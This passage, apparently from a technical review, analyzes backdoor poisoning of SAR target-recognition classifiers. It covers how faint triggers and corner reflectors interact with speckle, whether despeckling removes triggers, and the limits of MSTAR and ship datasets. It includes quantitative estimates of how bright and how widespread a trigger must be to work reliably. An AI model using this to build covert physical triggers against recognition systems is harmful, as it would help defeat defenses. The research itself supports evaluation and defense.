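|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 87% | 3.8 | 51% |
| 10 | 11 | 42% | 16.6 | 23% |
| 100 | 101 | 14% | 118.7 | 9% |

The multiplicative model would put the fluctuation at 100% in every row. Adding magnitudes understates the fluctuation and makes the trigger too bright, especially when it is faint. With S = 1, a real reflector's pixel is darker than the average ground about a third of the time, which cannot happen when magnitudes are added.

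A reflector of practical size may be far brighter than any in the table. Suppose that a square meter of grass returns as much energy as an object with a radar cross-section of 0.05 square meters. The reflector with 30-centimeter edges from the earlier example would then have an S of more than 7,000 and fluctuate by less than 2%. Speckle is hardly a problem for an attacker who can accept such a bright spot, but it becomes one if the trigger is supposed to be inconspicuous, because fainter reflectors fluctuate more. A faint pattern drawn on the chip doesn't fluctuate in this way.

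These figures apply to a reflector on the ground. When the reflector is on a vehicle, its echo interferes with a few strong echoes from the surrounding metal, so the result depends on the exact geometry rather than on speckle statistics.

### Whether speckle hides a trigger

Hou and colleagues argue that speckle masks triggers, which makes them hard to tell from ordinary variation. A network can still learn a pattern nobody can see because it has many chips to learn from.

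A drawn trigger might brighten nine ground pixels by 10% each. Single-look speckle gives each pixel a standard deviation of 100% of its mean brightness, so if the pixels vary independently, the trigger shifts their combined brightness by 0.1 × √9, or 0.3 standard deviations, which is too little to notice in one chip. Averaged over 150 poisoned chips, the shift grows to 0.3 × √150, or 3.7 standard deviations, and is easy to detect. Training has a similar effect to averaging because it adjusts one set of weights using all the chips. The trigger pushes the weights the same way each time, while the speckle pushes them in different directions.

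Even after learning the pattern, the network has to recognize the trigger in a single chip, where the difference is still 0.3 standard deviations. If the network is allowed to mistake at most 1% of clean chips for triggered ones, it will recognize only 2% of triggered chips. To recognize 95% of them, it needs a difference of about four standard deviations. A change of 10% per pixel reaches that only if it covers roughly 1,600 pixels, a tenth of a 128 by 128 chip. Neighboring pixels in real SAR images share some of their speckle, so the trigger would have to cover even more pixels.

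An invisible trigger therefore has to be spread out. Someone who can edit chips can add such a trigger, as Scharf and colleagues did when they multiplied class marks into whole backgrounds. But a corner reflector concentrates its energy in about one cell. For the network to recognize it in roughly 95% of chips, with false alarms in 1%, S has to be about 10, which makes the cell's average intensity 11. On uniform ground, speckle alone produces a cell that bright in only about one chip in eight. A reflector that works reliably would be among the brightest points on the ground, though an analyst might mistake it for a stone.

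That calculation also assumes that the reflector's position in the image is known. If the position changes with the vehicle's heading, the network has to check many cells, and a 1% chance of a false alarm in each would be far too high, so the reflector would have to be brighter still.

Experiments on photographs provide some evidence that networks can learn faint triggers. *Backdoor Attack with Sparse and Invisible Trigger* (2023) describes an optimized trigger that changes few pixels, so slightly that people can hardly see it. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on CIFAR-10 and on a collection of face photographs, while clean accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. But ordinary photographs contain little noise, so even a slight change to a few pixels is strong evidence that the trigger is present. Speckle could hide the same change in a single-look SAR chip.

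Speckle may also give the network an easier way to fit the poisoned chips than learning the trigger. Wan and colleagues argue that SAR classifiers overfit to speckle, which contains many features that don't carry over to new images. With only 150 poisoned chips, a network might memorize the speckle in each one instead of learning the faint trigger they share. It would then fit the false labels during training but ignore the trigger in new chips. A defender might add new speckle during training to make the classifier more robust, but this would make memorizing harder and could lead the network to learn the trigger.

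None of the SAR studies is known to have measured attack success at different ratios of trigger to speckle.

### Whether noise or filtering removes a trigger

*Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* (2023) reports that noise and compression can disable almost all invisible triggers in photographs, while visible objects, such as a red flower in a picture of a dog, remain much more effective. The strongest noise in that test had a standard deviation of 28, or 11% of the usual 0-to-255 brightness range. Single-look speckle is just as strong on a logarithmic chip that covers 50 decibels, because its standard deviation of 5.6 decibels is also 11% of the range.

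Speckle doesn't necessarily disable faint triggers in SAR chips, because a SAR network, unlike one trained on ordinary photographs, trains on speckled images and can learn to tolerate speckle. A change in the trigger's appearance between training and use may matter more. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) found that such changes weakened attacks on photographs. An attacker introduces this kind of change by drawing an identical spot in every poisoned chip and later relying on a real reflector that fluctuates by 42%.

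Defenders can also try to filter speckle out. The Lee filter, which Wan and colleagues call widely used, replaces each pixel x with

x̄ + b · (x − x̄)

where x̄ is the average of the surrounding pixels and b is a weight. In the standard version, b is zero where the pixels vary no more than speckle would make them, so the filter averages the ground and leaves sharp features partly intact. For single-look intensity, b = (1 − 1/C²)/2, where C is the relative fluctuation within the window. The table applies this to a bright spot one pixel wide, in a window of 7 by 7 pixels on uniform ground.

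| Trigger intensity S | Average intensity of the spot before filtering | Weight b | Intensity after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.26 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 101 | 0.48 | 50 |

The faintest spot almost disappears. The spot with S = 10 loses two thirds of its intensity but stands out more clearly than before, because the filter reduces the fluctuation of the ground from 100% to about 14%. A defender who despeckles chips to try to remove a corner reflector could therefore make the reflector easier for the network to recognize. Real spots cover several pixels and should survive filtering better than these.

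A median filter test on evasion attacks supports the same conclusion, since the scatterers used by Peng and colleagues mostly survived the filter and separately chosen pixels did not. Peng and colleagues also describe the scatterers as robust to random noise and Gaussian filtering.

No published study appears to compare the success of backdoor attacks on SAR classifiers before and after despeckling. Hou and colleagues report the closest result, for RRPD, a rival method described in its title as a purification defense for SAR. In shared training on MSTAR, with persistent attackers and α = 0.5, the attack succeeded 37.43% of the time with RRPD and 98.34% with plain averaging. Hou and colleagues adapted RRPD to shared training themselves and don't explain how, so the reduction can't be attributed to noise or filtering. Zeng and colleagues may have used noise or blurring as augmentations in *DACO-BD*,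 but their summary of the results doesn't separate the effect of any single augmentation.

One result in Hou's paper suggests that speckle accounts for only part of the defense's effect. In the parameter study, whose rates are lower than those in the main tables, Hou and colleagues varied the strength of the trigger pattern in the extra training chips. The attack succeeded about 15% of the time at a strength of 0.02 or less, and about 3% at 0.05. They don't mention changing the speckle between these runs, so the improvement seems to come from the stronger trigger pattern.

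Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Research progress on denoising algorithms for synthetic aperture radar images* that classic spatial filters can blur detail and preserve edges poorly, while wavelet filters can add false structures. A filter strong enough to remove a trigger may therefore also remove features that distinguish one vehicle from another. Accuracy may also fall if the defender filters only the chips the network receives in use, because the network was trained on unfiltered ones. If the defender filters the training chips as well, the network can learn whatever remains of the trigger.

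### L2 distance in a speckled image

Zeng and colleagues minimize L2 distance in *CMo-IABA*, but it is an even worse measure of visibility in SAR chips than in photographs. Two single-look chips of the same uniform grass field with independent speckle would look much the same to a person, yet at 128 by 128 pixels the L2 distance between them would be about 20. This assumes a logarithmic scale where 50 decibels run from 0 to 1, on which each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.11 and the difference between two matching pixels has a standard deviation of 0.16.

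The 3-by-3-pixel white square from the earlier comparison is obvious at a glance, even though its distance is only 3. Dividing the change in each pixel by the normal fluctuation there would be more informative, as in the estimates of 0.3 and four standard deviations above.

If an attacker overwrites nine neighboring ground pixels with exactly the average intensity, the patch is neither bright nor dark, but a defender could still find it by searching for areas that are too smooth. Speckle would almost never leave nine neighboring pixels with the same value. A pattern of independent pixel changes has the opposite flaw because it varies too much from one pixel to the next.

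### Adding speckle to a speckled chip

A researcher who wants to know whether a trigger survives new speckle might multiply existing chips by simulated speckle. This is convenient, but the chips already contain speckle, and multiplying by more doesn't remove it. If the original chip has a relative fluctuation of C and the simulated speckle has L looks, the result has a relative fluctuation of

√( (1 + C²)(1 + 1/L) − 1 )

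The table gives the results for a single-look chip, at the four strengths Hou and colleagues used in their speckle test.

| Simulated speckle | Fluctuation of uniform ground | Fluctuation of a reflector with S = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 14% |
| 8 looks | 112% | 38% |
| 4 looks | 122% | 52% |
| 2 looks | 141% | 73% |
| 1 look | 173% | 102% |

A real second pass from a new direction would have the fluctuations in the top row and a different speckle pattern. The simulation makes the ground too grainy and keeps much of the old pattern. The correlation between the old and new ground intensities is 0.89 with eight-look speckle and 0.58 with single-look speckle. A network that had memorized the speckle in a poisoned chip might therefore still recognize it.

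The error is larger for the reflector, which flickers up to seven times as much in the simulation as it would in reality. If a backdoor failed in such a test, the simulation might be the cause, and a real reflector could still trigger the backdoor. The test would then overstate how well noise works as a defense.

Wan and colleagues avoid part of the problem by applying the Lee filter before they multiply by new speckle. They do this with a probability of one half while computing image changes meant to fool networks they can't access. When they designed the changes on nine networks and tested them on a tenth, VGGNet16, the changes fooled it 62.0% of the time on MSTAR, compared with 26.8% to 44.3% for six other methods. Their method also uses a different optimizer, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the speckle step. The procedure is still flawed for testing a trigger, because the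 filter dims bright points and the multiplication then makes their brightness fluctuate as it would for grass.

A better simulation would generate new complex clutter for the ground, add the complex echoes of the vehicle and the reflector, and then take the magnitude. The result would include the cross term, so the reflector would fluctuate by the right amount. This method requires an estimate of the vehicle's echo without the ground, which is hard to extract from a finished chip. Recording the vehicle and reflector again from a few degrees away would avoid that difficulty, but it would also slightly change the vehicle's own bright spots.

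## What MSTAR and the ship datasets can show

Every SAR backdoor study with a known dataset uses MSTAR, whose images date from 1995 and 1996. Researchers can't record the same vehicles again with a reflector attached, so they can only test what they can add to the existing images.

### What MSTAR contains

*The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, by Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, documents the public images for the US Air Force. A Sandia National Laboratory radar recorded them in the X band (a wavelength of about three centimeters) at a resolution of one foot. The first collection took place near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995, and the second at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in November 1996. The release has 17,096 chips of 22 vehicles and the SLICY test object.

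The vehicles belong to ten types. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) lists the image counts for the standard split between depression angles of 17° and 15°. The table gives these counts for one vehicle of each type.

| Class | Training chips (17°) | Test chips (15°) |
|---|---|---|
| 2S1 (self-propelled gun) | 299 | 274 |
| BMP-2 (armored carrier) | 233 | 195 |
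| BRDM-2 (armored carrier) | 298 | 274 |
| BTR-60 (armored carrier) | 256 | 195 |
| BTR-70 (armored carrier) | 233 | 196 |
| D7 (bulldozer) | 299 | 274 |
| T-62 (tank) | 299 | 273 |
| T-72 (tank) | 232 | 196 |
| ZIL-131 (truck) | 299 | 274 |
| ZSU-23-4 (air defense gun) | 299 | 274 |
| Total | 2,747 | 2,425 |

Some researchers add two more BMP-2s and two more T-72s, which raises the totals to 3,671 and 3,203.

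### Why the standard test is easy

Keydel, Lee and Moore described the MSTAR program's plan to test algorithms under conditions that reflect real battlefields. The standard test is much easier. According to *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023), its training and test sets contain the same individual vehicles in the same configurations. Eight of the ten types have only one vehicle in the public release. Recognizing the T-62 in every test chip therefore shows only that a network can recognize one particular tank, which may have its own dents and equipment.

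The training and test views are also nearly the same. With 299 chips around a full circle, neighboring training chips are about 1.2° apart in heading, so almost every test chip has a close match in training that differs by two degrees of depression. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* describes chips at neighboring headings as near-duplicates and warns against random splits, which put them in both the training and test sets. *SRAW-Attack* uses a random split, with three training chips for every test chip, and its eight networks score between 96.2% and 99.7%.

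Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, criticize MSTAR for its grass scenes and centered vehicles. Centering also makes a backdoor attack easier, because a patch at a fixed pixel position always has the same offset from the vehicle's center. In a working system, the detector would cut out chips less precisely, so the offset would vary.

### How much the background reveals

Researchers have known since 2004 that the ground in MSTAR images helps to identify the vehicle. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* measures this by setting the central 96 by 96 pixels of each chip to zero and training a network on the remaining 16-pixel-wide frame. The network identifies the class 73.3% of the time, against 10% for guessing. Some of that accuracy may come from shadows, since a tall vehicle's shadow may reach slightly into the frame at MSTAR's low viewing angles.

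A network trained on the vehicle's surroundings shows only that the information is there. An ordinary network might ignore it, since a network that received only the central 64 by 64 pixels scored 98.5%, almost as much as the 99.1% for complete chips. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, therefore measured how much networks trained on complete chips use the background. They divided each chip into clutter (the ground), target and shadow, and calculated each region's Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players who cooperate. For the clutter C, with target T and shadow S, it is

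φ_C = ⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(C,T) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(C,T,S) − v(T,S)]

where v is the network's score for the correct class when only the listed regions are visible and dark noise fills the others. Each bracket is the amount that the clutter adds to the score, and the weights average over the six orders in which one could reveal the three regions. The table gives each region's share of the credit for four of the eight networks.

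| Network | Clutter | Target | Shadow | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-CNN | 27.1% | 53.2% | 19.7% | 97.2% |
| A-ConvNet | 35.9% | 44.5% | 19.6% | 95.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 37.8% | 36.5% | 25.7% | 98.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 49.7% | 27.4% | 23.0% | 98.2% |

The clutter's share averaged 36% across all eight networks and was largest in the most accurate one. The exact shares depend on what replaces a hidden region, and a chip with a patch of dark noise is unlike any training image. But other experiments also suggest that networks rely heavily on clutter. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* cites a test by Belloni and colleagues in which removing the clutter lowered a trained network's accuracy from 98% to 33%, while removing the target lowered it to 27%.

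Li and colleagues trace part of the effect to the ratio of the target's average brightness to the clutter's, which differs between classes but is similar in training and test chips of the same class. When they rescaled the clutter so that this ratio varied randomly between 11 and 14 decibels in every class, the clutter's share fell. The larger networks still used the clutter, apparently through its texture.

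*SRAW-Attack* offers weaker evidence. Besides its heat maps, it presents an evasion attack that warps the chip, allowing larger shifts in the background than in the center. The attack fooled the eight networks 78.6% of the time on average, compared with 74.1% for the best rival method. These averages combine changes to both regions, so they don't measure how much the networks rely on the background alone.

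### Consequences for backdoor experiments

A network with 99% accuracy misclassifies about 24 of the 2,425 test chips. A drop of half a percentage point adds only about 12 errors, too few to distinguish from an unlucky training run. Poisoning could also make the network worse at recognizing a tank's scattering centers with hardly any change in clean accuracy, because the network could still identify the tank from the ground around it. Testing the poisoned network and an unpoisoned one on chips with the background removed or exchanged could reveal this damage.

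MSTAR's open grass contains few bright objects besides the vehicles, so the standard test would rarely expose a backdoor that responds to any bright spot. Researchers can partly address this with the wider scenes in the MSTAR release, from which Wise and colleagues extracted about 1,160 chips without target vehicles, including 345 of isolated man-made objects such as small buildings. A researcher could check whether a poisoned network assigns these chips the attacker's target label more often than an unpoisoned one does.

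An attacker who keeps the labels correct and poisons 10% of a class with 299 chips can alter as few as 30 images, or about one for every 12° of heading. A single corner reflector mounted on the vehicle would be visible in only about eight of them. Results could depend heavily on which 30 chips the researcher picks, so the experiment needs several random selections. In shared training, each participant holds only part of the data. Hou and colleagues divided their MSTAR training set among ten participants, giving each about 281 chips. Three attackers who each poison 30% of their chips alter about 250, or 9% of the whole set.

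Researchers don't have access to the MSTAR vehicles, so they have to simulate any trigger that wasn't in the original scenes. A few objects already in the scenes could also serve as triggers. Wise and colleagues mark five of the eleven T-72s as carrying fuel barrels, one of them with reactive armor as well. Researchers could train a network with a false label on some of the tanks with barrels, then test whether it gives that label to a tank with barrels that was not in training. The echoes would be real, including any that bounce between the barrels and the hull. But apart from the T-62, whose only example also has barrels, the other classes offer no such comparison, so the network might learn "T-72 with barrels" rather than a trigger that works on any vehicle.

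### How uncertain a success rate is

Suppose that a trigger works on 260 of the 274 test chips of the 2S1, a success rate of 94.9%. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of underlying rates that fit this result:

[ p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured rate, n the number of chips and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.949 and n = 274, the interval runs from 91.6% to 96.9%. An attack with a measured rate of 93% on the same class may therefore be just as good.

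The formula assumes that the chips are independent, but near-duplicates are not. Speckle stays partly the same over about three degrees of heading. If all the chips within each three-degree arc behaved identically, the 274 chips would count as only about 120 independent ones, and the interval would widen to 89.4–97.6%.

The nine classes outside the target class together contain about 2,150 chips, which gives a margin of less than one percentage point. But the chips show only nine vehicles, so the margin applies to further images of those vehicles under the same conditions, not to another 2S1, a different field or a second training run. A single average can also hide large differences between classes, so a table of success rates by class would be more useful than a more precise average.

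### Checking the counts in the NADAFD study

Hou and colleagues list 2,814 training chips and 2,503 test chips for MSTAR, 67 and 78 more than the standard ten-vehicle set. The extra chips are all of the T-72, for which they list 299 training and 274 test chips instead of 232 and 196. They also swap the test counts of the 2S1 and the T-62, which differ by one chip.

The T-72 numbers could be a copying error, since 299 and 274 are the counts for most of the other classes. They also match six other T-72s in the records of Wise and colleagues, so the team may have used one of those. Either way, the discrepancy probably changes the average results little, because the T-72 would make up 11% of the test set instead of 8%. It matters more to anyone repeating the experiment, since some of those six tanks carry fuel barrels and the standard one doesn't.

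### The ship datasets

Liu and colleagues summarize the two ship collections that SAR backdoor studies have used.

| | OpenSARShip | FUSAR-Ship |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Sentinel-1 satellites, C band | Gaofen-3 satellite, C band |
| Resolution | 2.7 to 22 m | 1.1 to 1.7 m |
| Images | 26,679 | 5,243 |
| Classes | 16 | 15 main classes, 98 subclasses |

Labels in the ship datasets are less reliable than MSTAR's. The makers of a ship dataset can match radar images to ship tracking signals, but Liu and colleagues call wrong labels a significant problem. These errors make poisoned images somewhat harder to identify, because a defender who searches for mislabeled ships will also find accidental errors.

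Both collections have a few common classes and many rare ones. FUSAR-Ship has only 53 images per subclass on average. Poisoning 5% of the collection would alter 262 images. If the attacker labeled them all as one average-sized subclass, false examples would outnumber real ones by about five to one. Researchers usually leave out the rarest classes, but there is no standard subset. The results of *CMo-IABA* and *DACO-BD* on FUSAR-Ship are therefore hard to interpret without a list of the classes and their sizes.

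Hou and colleagues used six classes of OpenSARShip, with 200 training images each. The test classes range from 121 fishing vessels to 811 container ships, which make up a third of the test set. The classes also overlap in meaning. "Cargo ship" and "general cargo" are separate labels, and a bulk carrier is also a cargo ship. If the target label is "cargo ship", even an unpoisoned network may assign it to many other ships.

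The 3-by-3-pixel trigger represents objects of very different sizes in the two datasets. On MSTAR it is about 60 centimeters wide. With ten-meter pixels, the usual spacing in Sentinel-1's standard images, it is 30 meters wide, longer than many fishing boats. A strong reflector can produce a blur that large, but it would have to stand out against the echo from a whole section of a ship.

Some ship accuracies in Hou's main table also fit the size of the MSTAR test set (2,503 images) better than that of the ship test set (2,483). The table lists plain averaging without an attack at 92.81%, which matches 2,323 correct answers out of 2,503. No whole number out of 2,483 gives that figure (2,304 would be 92.79% and 2,305 would be 92.83%). All eleven ship accuracies for NADAFD also fit 2,503, and only one fits 2,483. Averages over several runs could give any percentage, but they would be very unlikely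 to fit the wrong total every time. Someone may have divided by the wrong number, which would change each accuracy by less than one percentage point. Without an explanation, the ship results deserve some caution.

### Harder tests

MSTAR allows stricter tests than the usual one. A researcher could train on one BMP-2 or T-72 and add the trigger to chips of another, to test whether the backdoor depends on the individual vehicle. The release also allows tests with larger changes in depression angle, since it has 287 or 288 chips at 30° and 303 at 45° for each of four vehicles: the 2S1, the BRDM-2, the ZSU-23-4 and one T-72.

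Adding those steep views to the training set would cause a new problem. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* tested what happens when most classes have training images at the test angle and a few don't. When the missing classes' nearest training images were 45° away, accuracy on those classes was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no class had images at the test angle. The network assigned 89.5% of the missing classes' chips to classes it had seen at that angle. On MSTAR, a network trained on steep views of four vehicles might similarly learn that a steep view means one of those four. If one of them were the attacker's target class, the backdoor would seem more effective at 45° than it is.

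SAMPLE, the Air Force dataset that pairs measured and synthetic images, would let researchers plant a trigger in synthetic images and test it on measured ones. The synthetic images come from computer models, so someone with access to the models could attach a virtual object and simulate the echoes that bounce between it and the vehicle. The measured images show MSTAR vehicles and have the same limits as MSTAR. There are also fewer of them than in MSTAR, so 10% of one class would be only about 13 images. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* notes that only part of the dataset is public, though US government agencies and their contractors can get all of it.

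ATRNet-STAR is much larger. Liu and colleagues used a drone to image 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, including a city, a factory and woodland, at depression angles from 15° to 60°. They count 194,324 images, but each appears in two coordinate systems, so about 97,000 are distinct. The vehicles are off center, and buildings and trees partly hide some of them.

Its basic test has weaknesses similar to MSTAR's. It splits the images at random, and each view exists in four polarizations (combinations of horizontal and vertical waves sent and received). About 97% of the test images should therefore share a view with a training image. The team also seldom moved the vehicles. This may help explain why a network that couldn't see the vehicle still identified it 63.3% of the time, against 2.5% for guessing.

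A harder version trains on open ground and tests in the city, the factory and the woodland. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, accuracy fell from 96.8% in the training scenes to 22.8% in the new ones. Hiding the background raised accuracy in the new scenes to 30.8%, so the background was now misleading the network. For backdoor research, this test has the opposite problem from MSTAR. A network that is wrong on three quarters of clean images may often give the target label without any trigger, so the comparison with an unpoisoned network is essential. Training at 30° and testing at 45°, where accuracy was 71%, would be a more useful middle ground.

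No published backdoor test appears to use SAMPLE, ATRNet-STAR or MSTAR's steeper views. ATRNet-STAR would especially suit tests of physical triggers. Liu and colleagues placed corner reflectors and a test object like SLICY at the site, which would allow the same brightness comparison that SLICY allows in MSTAR. The team also offers the raw echoes on request, so a researcher could add a reflector's simulated echo before forming the image.

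New measurements are also more practical than they were in the 1990s. *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR* presents radar images of scale-model military vehicles from many directions, and a laboratory with such models could attach an object to them. The vehicles in ATRNet-STAR are ordinary cars, buses and trucks, so researchers could run full-size tests by hiring a few of the same makes and models and recording them from a drone.
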